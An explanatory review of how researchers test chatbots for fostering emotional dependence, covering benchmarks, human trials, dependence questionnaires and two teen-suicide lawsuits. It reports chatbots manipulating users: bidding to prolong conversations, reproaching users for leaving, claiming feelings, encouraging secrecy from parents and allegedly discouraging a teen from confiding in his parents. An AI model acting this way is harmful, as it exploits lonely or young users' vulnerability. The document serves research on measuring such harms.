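# Testing AI systems with human participants and real users for addictive and exploitative behaviour

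## What these tests are for and the words they use

Researchers test AI systems with human participants to learn how talking with a machine affects people over days, weeks or months. Most of these systems are chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what words come next. The usual safety test of such a model involves no users. A researcher sends it a prompt and checks the reply for insults, falsehoods or dangerous instructions. This works well enough for faults that are visible in the reply, but badly for emotional dependence, compulsive use and manipulation, because each reply can look harmless while the person reading them comes to depend on the chatbot.

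Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call such behaviour compositional, meaning that no single reply is at fault but the pattern has a worrying effect when it repeats across a conversation. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that it understands her better than her friends do. A reply that thanks her warmly and asks about her day would pass almost any content check, and it would still pass three months later, when she has stopped ringing her friends. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, find the same gradual escalation in reported cases of serious harm. The user shows a little affection or reliance, the chatbot accepts it, and the user's next message goes slightly further. By the end, the chatbot accepts a view of the relationship that it would have rejected in the first exchange.

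### Two court cases

Two American lawsuits made this concern widely known, and state legislatures have since passed laws on chatbots. In each suit, parents allege that a chatbot played a part in their teenage child's suicide.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida, suing the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters, along with its two founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that she also claimed the relationship led him to withdraw from his family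 and that the platform did not respond adequately when he spoke of harming himself. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. The court made no finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

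In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still open, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing the maker of ChatGPT and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says that he broke its terms of use, that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and that he had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal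 thoughts since the age of 11, years before he began using it. At the end of January 2026 a judge ordered that the case be coordinated with about a dozen others against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The latest reported step came in August 2026, when a judge approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

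OpenAI's defence raises a difficulty that affects the whole subject. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and a transcript shows only what the system wrote, not what would have happened to that person without it. To estimate that, researchers have to compare many people.

### How common this use is

The lawsuits concern a small number of users, but people commonly turn to chatbots for company or support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, gives recent figures. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults used chatbots, and 14% of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. Pew's 2025 survey of American teenagers found that 64% used chatbots, whether for homework or anything else, and 28% used them almost daily. In Britain, the government's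 AI Security Institute found in 2025 that around a third of the people it surveyed had used a chatbot for emotional support in the previous year. The British figure includes people who tried this only once, so it is not directly comparable with the American 14%.

JCOTS notes that, among people in the British survey who sought emotional support from AI, only 5% used chatbots marketed for companionship, while most used general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. It therefore makes sense to define a companion chatbot as any chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant.

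### Terms for the test, the user and the system

In a static benchmark, a researcher or a program scores a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and no person or adaptive partner responds to those replies. An interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns, measures its effect on the user, or does both. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the two as ends of a spectrum and add that the distinction does not depend on who does the testing. A program that plays a user and adapts to each reply can make a test interactive, while a study in which people judge single replies is still static.

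Two terms describe the user. Emotional dependence is the feeling that one needs the chatbot, with distress when separated from it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms health, work or relationships. It is not a clinical diagnosis, though researchers have questionnaires for both. Writers often fail to distinguish the two. Gulf News describes Setzer as "emotionally dependent" on the chatbot, while *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary by law professor Goldman on the May 2025 ruling, says he was allegedly "addicted" to it. Evidence of dependence would be distress at separation, whereas evidence of addiction would be loss of control over use.

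Heavy use, attachment and harm can occur separately, as an invented family shows. The mother, a translator, has a chatbot open eight hours a day but would switch to a cheaper one tomorrow. She uses it heavily, without attachment or harm. The grandfather, a widower, talks to one for fifteen minutes each evening, has given it a name and would miss it, but he sleeps well and still plays cards every week. He is attached but so far no worse off. The teenage son spends less time on it than his mother does, but he uses it at two in the morning, no longer much enjoys it, and has begun to miss school. He is the one being harmed, but measuring hours of use would have picked out his mother, and asking about fondness would have picked out his grandfather. Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. In dependence, wanting can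 outlast liking, as it does for the son.

Addictive behaviour of a system is conduct or design that makes compulsive use or dependence more likely, so calling a system addictive is a claim about cause. JCOTS lists design features that researchers associate with dependence, including replies that end in a teasing follow-up question, but such a question is addictive only if it leads users to more compulsive use than they would otherwise have had. Exploitative behaviour is conduct that uses a person's weakness, loneliness, age or distress to gain time, money, data or compliance. A reader can often recognise it in a transcript, for instance when a chatbot answers a lonely user's goodnight with a reproach for leaving. Whether the reproach kept the user talking is a separate question about its effect on the user. A patient, courteous chatbot that is available at every hour might also foster dependence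 in some people without exploiting anyone. Neither term requires that a developer meant harm.

### Cause, chance and the size of an effect

Suppose a survey finds that the people who talk to chatbots most are also the loneliest. This is a correlation, meaning that two measurements rise together. The chatbot may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have sought out the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have left people both lonelier and with more time to chat. Surveying more people would not show which explanation is right. JCOTS concludes that a growing body of work correlates chatbot use with emotional harm, but that there is still little evidence that chatbot use causes this harm across whole populations.

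Random assignment is the standard remedy. Researchers might recruit 1,000 people and toss a coin to decide whether each person gets a chatbot with an affectionate manner or the same chatbot with a plain manner for a month. The people with the plain chatbot are the control group, which the researchers compare with the others. Random assignment spreads people who are lonely, ill or newly divorced roughly evenly across both groups, along with every trait that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ in dependence by more than chance would readily produce, the chatbot's manner is the likely reason. This kind of experiment is called a randomised controlled trial. What it measures depends on the control group. Giving that group a plain chatbot isolates the effect of affection, whereas giving it no chatbot would show the effect of having one at all.

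Studies measure loneliness or dependence on different scales, so a rise of two points in one may mean more than a rise of five in another. A standardised effect size puts them on a common footing by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

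If the affectionate group averages 52 on a loneliness scale, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely. A person picked at random from the treated group would score higher than one picked from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot's manner made no difference. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the study has not ruled out an effect of zero.

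A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the affectionate chatbot leaves 98 users in 100 unchanged and raises the loneliness of the other two by 20 points, a drastic change. The group average then rises by only 0.4 points, and *d* is about 0.04. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. This matters in practice because the gravest reported harms affect a small share of a very large number of users. JURIST cites OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with it in a given week.

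### The range of methods

The available methods run from tests with no human participant to the study of ordinary life.

| Method | Who talks to the system | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | Nobody; a program sends set messages | How a model replies to a given message, cheaply and repeatably |
| Simulated users | A language model instructed to play a person | How a model's conduct changes over a conversation, including under pressure that would be unsafe to put on a real person |
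| Short experiments | Volunteers, for minutes or hours | Whether a particular behaviour changes a choice, belief or mood straight away |
| Long randomised trials | Volunteers, over weeks | Whether a chatbot or a feature of it changes loneliness, dependence or habits |
| Studies of released products | Ordinary users, in their own lives | What people actually do, how often, and which patterns of use accompany harm |

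More human involvement does not make a method better in every respect. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and realism. Logs of real conversations have the highest ecological validity, meaning they are closest to ordinary use, and there are enough of them to include rare events. But companies hold most of these logs, studying them exposes private information, and researchers can seldom use them to establish what caused what. Controlled studies with people can isolate a cause, but they are more expensive and more artificial. A paid volunteer who opens an app because the instructions require it is not much like a teenager using it at two in the morning.

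Methods without people have a different weakness in construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Singh and colleagues use simulated users to score how far a model accepts or resists a user's growing attachment, which measures the model's behaviour but not its effect on a person. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a friendly reply may or may not foster dependence, and that only measurements of the person can settle which. They also suggest that once experiments with people have tied a particular behaviour to a particular effect, researchers can return to cheap fixed prompts and count how often a model shows that behaviour, with some reason to believe that the count matters.

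## Why tests with fixed prompts miss dependence

Most safety tests of language models score one reply at a time, according to reviews that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Most tests that run over several turns are designed around a malicious user, such as someone trying to talk a model into giving dangerous instructions. Neither kind of test covers a person who chats with a companion chatbot every evening. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that static benchmarks are inadequate for this kind of use because they miss harm that develops during a conversation, treat all users alike, and grade the model's text without measuring its effect on the reader.

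### Harm that develops during a conversation

Compositional harm, where acceptable replies add up to a worrying pattern, is partly a matter of counting. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies contain a mild bid for more contact, such as "don't go yet, I want to hear the rest". A benchmark of 1,000 prompts would find about 100 mild cases, which would alarm hardly anyone. But a person who gets 40 replies a day meets four bids a day, and in 28 days:

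0.10 × 40 × 28 = 112 bids

Two users can have very different experiences with chatbots that get the same benchmark score, because the score doesn't measure how many bids to keep talking each user receives, or when. Suppose a chatbot makes such a bid in 10% of its replies, both on the benchmark and in use. Over four weeks, someone who gets 40 replies a day receives 112 bids, while someone who gets five a day receives 14. A second chatbot might make no bids in ordinary conversation and one every time the user says goodbye. If a tenth of the benchmark's prompts are goodbyes, this chatbot also scores 10%. These differences don't prove harm, since a user might ignore every bid.

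Harmful behaviour can also appear only after several turns, so a test that stops at the first reply misses it. The best evidence comes from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), which tested for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood, in five-turn conversations between a simulated user and each of four models from 2024. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came in turns two to five.

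This finding shows that single-turn tests miss many of the conversations in which the behaviour occurs, but it does not show that the behaviour becomes more frequent as a conversation goes on. If a model had the same 20% chance of claiming a feeling in each of five turns, about 70% of first appearances would still come after the first turn, because there are four later turns. Better evidence of build-up is that further human-like behaviour was more likely in the turns after a human-like reply. Even this may partly reflect the topic, because conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour.

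### One user standing in for everyone

Testers who use a fixed set of prompts assume what Ibrahim and colleagues call a universal user. Real users differ in age, knowledge and state of mind, and models adjust to them. The team cite one experiment in which models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and another in which a model's refusals of dangerous requests varied with the kind of person the user appeared to be. They suggest that models may also reply differently to users who express distress or habitually treat the chatbot as a friend.

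The same reply can also affect one user more than another. Suppose a user asks whether to bother going to a party, and the chatbot replies that a quiet night in sounds lovely and that it will be around to talk. This is small talk to a student with a full diary, but a reason to stay at home for someone who has told the chatbot for weeks that it is her only friend. A benchmark sends the question once, with no history, so it gives the reply the same grade for both users.

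### Grading text without measuring people

The third objection is about construct validity. A grader can mark a reply as manipulative without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision. This difficulty doesn't arise with illegal content, because the text itself is the problem.

This objection is the hardest to answer by improving a benchmark, because a simulated user cannot become dependent. Longer conversations can still reveal behaviour that appears late or repeatedly, and a wider range of simulated users can reduce the reliance on one imagined person.

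### Building a test around the user

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles for better tests. The first is to choose scenarios based on why and how people use a system. They distinguish users who set out to harm others, users who are harmed themselves, and users who harm others by accident. Dependence belongs to the second group, and their example is a user who relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. They also distinguish ways of using a model, from handing over a task to talking with no particular goal. A test of dependence needs plenty of aimless conversation, which ordinary capability benchmarks leave out.

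Their second principle is to measure the effect on people. Before the test begins, researchers should write down which property of the model they expect to cause a visible behaviour, and how they expect that behaviour to change the user. For the invented chatbot above, the property might be training that rewards long conversations, the behaviour would be the bids, and the change might be that users come back sooner or feel worse when they cannot. The researchers then know to vary the bids and measure the users. Suitable measures include questionnaires about feelings and beliefs, the number of messages and the gaps between them, and what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the chatbot's advice.

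The form of human participation should match the question, since each form trades realism against control. Simulation is most useful where a live test would put people at risk, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. But simulated users can oversimplify marginalised groups, so they may be least accurate for some of the people researchers most want to protect.

### The case for benchmarks

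Benchmarks remain popular partly because a program can send several hundred prompts to a new model and grade the replies without recruiting anyone. Every model gets the same prompts, so researchers can easily compare models, check whether an update made one worse, and repeat each other's tests. No participant has to spend a month with a chatbot that might harm them. Benchmarks are also faster. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that large studies with people can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear far more often. By the time such a study was finished, people would usually have stopped using the model it tested.

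A good benchmark can also start from users' real experiences. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", found 698, and picked 53 detailed personal accounts. They sorted what the users described into about 30 kinds of behaviour, including giving the chatbot a name, turning to it in grief and preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote prompts for each kind, and the team removed the weakest, leaving 368.

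Kaffee and colleagues graded chatbot replies for both reinforcing companionship and maintaining boundaries. A reply reinforces companionship if it flatters the user, claims human feelings, tries to prolong the conversation or presents the chatbot as better than people. The team adapted some of these labels from DarkBench, an earlier benchmark. A reply maintains boundaries if it points the user towards other people, admits professional limits or resists being treated as a person. One prompt thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands the user. OpenAI's o3-mini offered to be there at any time but also reminded the user that they deserve support from people nearby, so its reply counted as both. Across all four models tested, reinforcing behaviour was much more common than boundary-setting.

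INTIMA partly answers the complaint about a universal user, because its prompts portray users who are lonely, bereaved or in love with the chatbot. But the user in these prompts has often already declared an attachment, and the test cannot show how the chatbot's earlier replies contributed to it. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reports that the original evaluation used only one automated judge and one sample. The newer study applied the same measures to each turn in which a simulated user disclosed something personal, and used three judges. All three chose different labels in only about 1.57% of cases, but that figure excludes cases where two judges agreed and the third did not.

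### What ImpactBench measures

The largest recent effort is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It covers harms and benefits in areas ranging from financial advice to learning, and includes criteria on emotional dependence. A simulated user talks with the model for up to six turns and adapts to its replies, so ImpactBench is interactive in the sense used here, not a fixed-prompt test. It involves no real users, which makes it a good test of how much a benchmark can measure without them.

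Outside experts and organisations supply many of the criteria by answering an open call. They submit a definition of what they want to measure, evidence that it matters, a scenario, and instructions for judging a reply. The team took further criteria from existing benchmarks, including HumaneBench, which tests whether a model keeps to principles of humane technology even when instructed to ignore them. A language model drafted the final wording of each criterion, and experts within the project checked it. The final set contains 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, with 460 describing desirable behaviour and 349 describing undesirable behaviour.

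For each criterion, a language model writes three scenarios, each with an adult version and a version for a teenager aged 13 to 17. Ten models each have all six conversations, which gives 60 conversations per criterion and 48,540 in total. Another language model reads each finished conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The model under test passes if a desirable behaviour is present or an undesirable one is absent. Overall, models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding undesirable behaviour.

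The emotional dependence results are worse. The average pass rate was 35.0% across the 12 undesirable behaviours, which include declaring love, encouraging secrecy from parents and claiming a unique understanding of the user. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, passed 43 of its 72 conversations (59.7%). The lowest pass rate, 1.7% (one conversation in 60), was for avoiding invitations to keep talking or come back. A criterion that nearly every conversation fails cannot separate better models from worse ones, and this one may count ordinary politeness, such as "let me know how it goes", as a failure. The yes-or-no verdict also has the same counting problem, because a conversation with one such invitation gets the same fail as a conversation with six.

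Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that models behaved less safely with teenagers on some of these criteria. On the three desirable behaviours, the pass rate fell from 66.7% in adult conversations to 58.9% in teenage ones. The largest drop, 20 percentage points, was in giving emotional support without claiming affection or claiming to be the only one available. Models also claimed to have personal thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers.

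These gaps are based on few conversations. Each age group had 90 (three criteria, three scenarios and ten models), so the fall from 66.7% to 58.9% is a difference of seven conversations, and the 20-point drop is a difference of six out of 30. For the 12 undesirable behaviours combined, the confidence interval for the difference between the age groups included zero. The team also caution that the design does not isolate age as the cause, because the scenarios and the simulated user's messages changed along with it. The results justify a closer look at how models treat teenagers, but they do not establish that models are generally less safe with them.

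The pass rates also do not measure how often any of this happens in ordinary use, because the simulated user has hidden instructions to provoke a failure. Reviewers within the project judged that it put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but on four criteria taken from HumaneBench, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time. Some experts questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. More careful judging cannot resolve that doubt, because it is about whether the criterion describes a harm at all.

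### Whether a score can stand in for an effect on people

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably argue that if experiments linked a benchmark score to dependence, researchers could use the score as a proxy instead of measuring dependence directly. Doctors use blood pressure this way to judge the risk of stroke, because long studies of patients have linked the two. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this argument in principle, but the link would be difficult to show.

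Researchers could test a single behaviour by randomly assigning people to versions of one chatbot that differ only in how often they bid for more contact, then measuring dependence after some weeks. If more bids led to more dependence, there would be a reason to count bids in a benchmark. In a related experiment, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had 1,101 people talk with either a highly or a minimally human-like chatbot, and found that their automated measurements matched how human-like people thought it was. This kind of check is valuable, and rare for a benchmark. But people can see a chatbot as human-like without depending on it. The two chatbots also differed in their whole manner of talking, so the experiment cannot show which of the 14 behaviours made the difference.

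The other route is to compare whole models and ask whether their benchmark scores predict what happens to their users. Vaccaro and colleagues set out a version of this for a different problem, namely how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, but the method carries over. Researchers would measure the effect on people for a number of models and fit an equation of this form:

*effect on people* ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

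The data determine each weight β. Because an equation with enough weights can fit almost any data, those models must also predict results that weren't used to set the weights. For their proxies, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such predictions should account for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. This corresponds to a correlation above 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25 between a proxy and its target, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

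Even the stricter standard would be hard to check, because the sample size is the number of models. Suppose researchers tested ten models and found a correlation of 0.5 between benchmark score and users' dependence. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, so they could not rule out a correlation of zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models, each with its own group of people using it for weeks. They would also have to show that the score measures something more specific than general ability. Vaccaro and colleagues point to research in which safety scores often rose with general ability, so a benchmark might seem to predict dependence when it only distinguishes newer models from older ones.

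A proxy that passed this test could still fail in use. ImpactBench tests models through the programming interface, whereas people use finished products that add memory, instructions and safeguards, any of which can change the replies. A score that predicts the average effect on adults may predict little about the effect on a lonely 14-year-old. Developers who know which phrases lower the score can also train a model to avoid them while it still holds users' attention in other ways. The score would then become a worse predictor of the effect on users, and researchers would notice only if they measured people again. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore keep human trials in their plan, as spot checks and whenever a forecast crosses a danger threshold. ImpactBench has not reached the stage where such checks would begin. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call its criteria proxies for human impact and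 leave it to later research to link them to what happens to users.

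## How dependence is measured in a person

Researchers need to measure dependence in people to find out whether a benchmark score predicts it. They mostly use questionnaires, many of which psychologists wrote for relationships between humans. Of the four that appear often in chatbot research, the ADS-9 and the PCUS measure a person's tie to the chatbot, the ULS-8 measures loneliness, and the Lubben scale measures contact with family and friends.

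### Emotional dependence and problematic use

In *Concept of Affective Dependence and Validation of an Affective Dependence Scale*, Sirvent-Ruiz, Moral-Jiménez and colleagues (2022) developed the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) to measure dependence on another human being. They regard some dependence in close relationships as normal, and as pathological only when it causes excessive suffering. The scale has two groups of items: submission, which means adapting and giving in to the other person, and craving, which means urgently needing them, to the point of distress. People rate how far each statement applies to them, and a higher score means more dependence. The researchers found that both groups of items agreed well with a longer, established inventory, but that inventory is also about human relationships.

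Submission is a poor measure of dependence on a chatbot. A dependent person gives way to a human partner's plans and demands, but a chatbot mostly does what its user wants. Someone who craves a chatbot intensely could therefore score near the bottom on submission and get the same total as someone who scores moderately high on both. To tell these people apart, researchers need to report craving and submission scores separately.

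The Emotional Dependence Questionnaire was also designed for relationships between people, so not all of its items suit chatbots. According to *The Impact of Insecure Attachment on Emotional Dependence on a Partner*, it has 23 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely false) to 6 (a perfect description). One is about changing plans whenever the partner shows up. A chatbot is always available, so a user could arrange the whole day around it and still truthfully reject that statement. An item about fear of abandonment applies more easily to chatbots, because a company can alter or withdraw them.

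Some researchers rewrite items from existing scales. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, took only the craving items from a scale of emotional dependence, replaced the romantic partner with AI, and revised any item that still sounded romantic. Five experts then rated the new wording. At least four approved each item, and average approval was 96%. Expert approval doesn't show that a teenager with a high score is dependent. Testing that would require comparing scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as a clinical interview.

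The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) needs less rewriting because its developers in Taiwan designed it for ChatGPT. It measures excessive or poorly controlled use, again by adding up or averaging ratings. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a similar questionnaire and mentions an item typical of this kind of scale, about trying to cut back and failing. But ChatGPT is also a tool for work. A translator with a deadline may think about it all day and be anxious when it is offline. Items about preoccupation and unease could give her a high score even though she has no trouble stopping in the evening.

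Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, adapted a questionnaire on problematic internet use instead, for a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. They cite a reliability of 0.91 for it, but that figure comes from the original internet version. The statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For *k* items with similar spread and an average correlation of *r* between them:

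*α* = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Eight items with an average correlation of only 0.40 give an alpha of 0.84, and adding more items of the same kind raises it further. A high alpha therefore means that the items measure something in common, which could be dependence, general unhappiness or enthusiasm for technology.

### Loneliness and social contact

The ULS-8 is an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Psychologists shortened the scale in 1987 using the answers of American university students. People rate how often each statement is true of them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 8 to 32. One item is about having nobody to turn to. The scale measures how lonely people feel, so someone with a large family can have a high score.

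The six-item version of the Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) measures contact through three questions about relatives and three about friends, such as how many relatives the person could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), for a total between 0 and 30. A total below 12 suggests a risk of isolation. Researchers established that threshold with older people living at home in Europe, so it may not suit a student who has recently moved to a new city.

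Liu and colleagues used both the loneliness scale and the Lubben scale, which together can show changes that either would miss alone. For example, a woman who talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped calling two friends may feel that she has somebody to turn to, so her loneliness score improves while her Lubben score falls. A study that measured only loneliness would record a benefit. The Lubben score could also mislead if she counts the chatbot as a friend, but researchers can prevent this by asking participants to count only people.

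Neither scale measures dependence itself, since a person may be lonely and isolated without caring about a chatbot, or may have a busy social life and still be unable to stop using one.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers also learn little from a single questionnaire about how a person's relationship with a chatbot is changing. Liking an experience and wanting more of it normally rise and fall together, but in dependence they can stop doing so. To detect this, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

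Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured liking and wanting in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To measure liking, the team asked participants after each conversation to rate from 0 to 100 how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Participants also reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the team called separation distress and used to measure wanting.

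The researchers then looked at the direction of each person's ratings. In simplified form, they fitted a line for liking and another for wanting:

*rating* = *starting level* + *slope* × *time*

A participant's likeability ratings might fall steadily from 80 in the first session to 61 in the twentieth, giving a slope for liking of −1 point per session. If the same person's weekly sadness ratings are 30, 38, 45 and 54, the slope for wanting is about +8 points per week. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern of falling liking and rising wanting as a signal of dependency.

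They sorted participants into four profiles:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned engagement | Rises | Rises | 45.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falls | Falls | 18.1% |
| Healthy satiation | Rises | Does not rise | 13.8% |
| Signals of dependency | Falls | Rises | 23.0% |

The last row does not show that 23% of people were becoming dependent. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would happen in about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the 23% observed. Some people will always fall into this group because ratings fluctuate. The profile becomes informative when researchers compare how common it is among people randomly assigned to different chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues went on to do.

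Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something has ended without feeling any urge to go back to it. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of the increase may reflect the approaching end of the study. The team could not measure the urge by counting conversations, because the study's schedule set the number. They did ask whether participants intended to seek AI companionship in future, which is closer to wanting but still measures what people expect to do.

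### What people do

Self-reports can be wrong because people are embarrassed or have not noticed their own habits. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research on students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Part of that gap may come from definitions, since a student who tells a chatbot about a bad day while revising might fit the researchers' category without thinking of the exchange as companionship. Still, a questionnaire that asked only about companionship would have missed most of this behaviour.

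Kirk and colleagues therefore added a measure of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took a few extra minutes. Giving up that time is weak but real evidence that the parting matters, whereas answering on a 100-point scale requires no sacrifice. After the month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not, so the choice and the questionnaire were at least partly measuring the same thing.

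Politeness could also explain the goodbyes, since many people say please and thank you to machines. Kirk and colleagues compared the result with a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye. If that 28% is mostly politeness, a month of conversation increases goodbyes beyond what politeness explains. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and those who finished a month of daily sessions may have been more conscientious to begin with.

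Goodbyes were also relatively common among people who used the coldest, most formal version of the chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. These participants may have hoped for some warmth at the end, or just wanted to finish properly. Goodbyes are a useful measure alongside the ratings but too ambiguous to replace them. Because the measure is taken only once, it cannot show whether a habit is forming.

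### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

Trials with volunteers from the general population include few people in serious trouble. To find such people, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, searched Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". The team, led from the University of British Columbia (UBC), collected 794 posts and comments. In 334 of them, from 14 communities, users described their own addictive use of chatbots.

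The researchers compared these accounts with a model of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which has six components:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it for the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad when they cannot do it.
- **Conflict:** it interferes with work, study or relationships.
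- **Relapse:** they try to cut down and fail.

One user described almost everything on the list. The user kept deleting the app and reinstalling it, found nothing else exciting, felt chest pain when doing anything else, and could relieve the stress only by chatting.

Only 197 of the 334 Reddit entries contained any symptom. Among those 197, salience appeared in 55.3%, conflict in 32.0%, relapse in 22.8%, withdrawal in 19.3% and mood modification in 14.2%. The published list of symptoms does not include tolerance. As a share of all 334 entries, conflict drops to about 19% and withdrawal to about 11%. Writers may have had symptoms they didn't mention, since nobody asked about them. The sample also consists of people who already thought they might be addicted, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common addiction is among users.

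Shen and colleagues sorted the cases by what held people's attention. Of those they could classify, 125 centred on role-play in fictional worlds, 86 on a chatbot as friend or partner, and 13 on endless questions and answers. The ADS-9 suits people who treat a chatbot as a partner. But someone who spends all day writing stories with dozens of characters may not crave any one of them, so they could score low on emotional dependence even if their schoolwork is collapsing.

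Three people did the coding, and the team measured how well they agreed with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when a symptom is rare. If two coders each tick "withdrawal" at random in 10% of posts, they will agree on 82% of posts, mostly because both leave the box empty. If they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.44. Shen and colleagues' coders started with a kappa of 0.69. Many of their disagreements were about users who discussed addiction in general, so the team restricted the analysis to first-hand accounts and reached 0.78 on a new batch. The coders then divided the remaining 581 entries among themselves.

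### Language models as coders

Reading posts by hand limits a study to hundreds of cases. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the language model LLaMA-3.3 to process 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. The model extracted 8,207 interactions between a user and a chatbot and labelled each for signs of addiction based on Griffiths' six components.

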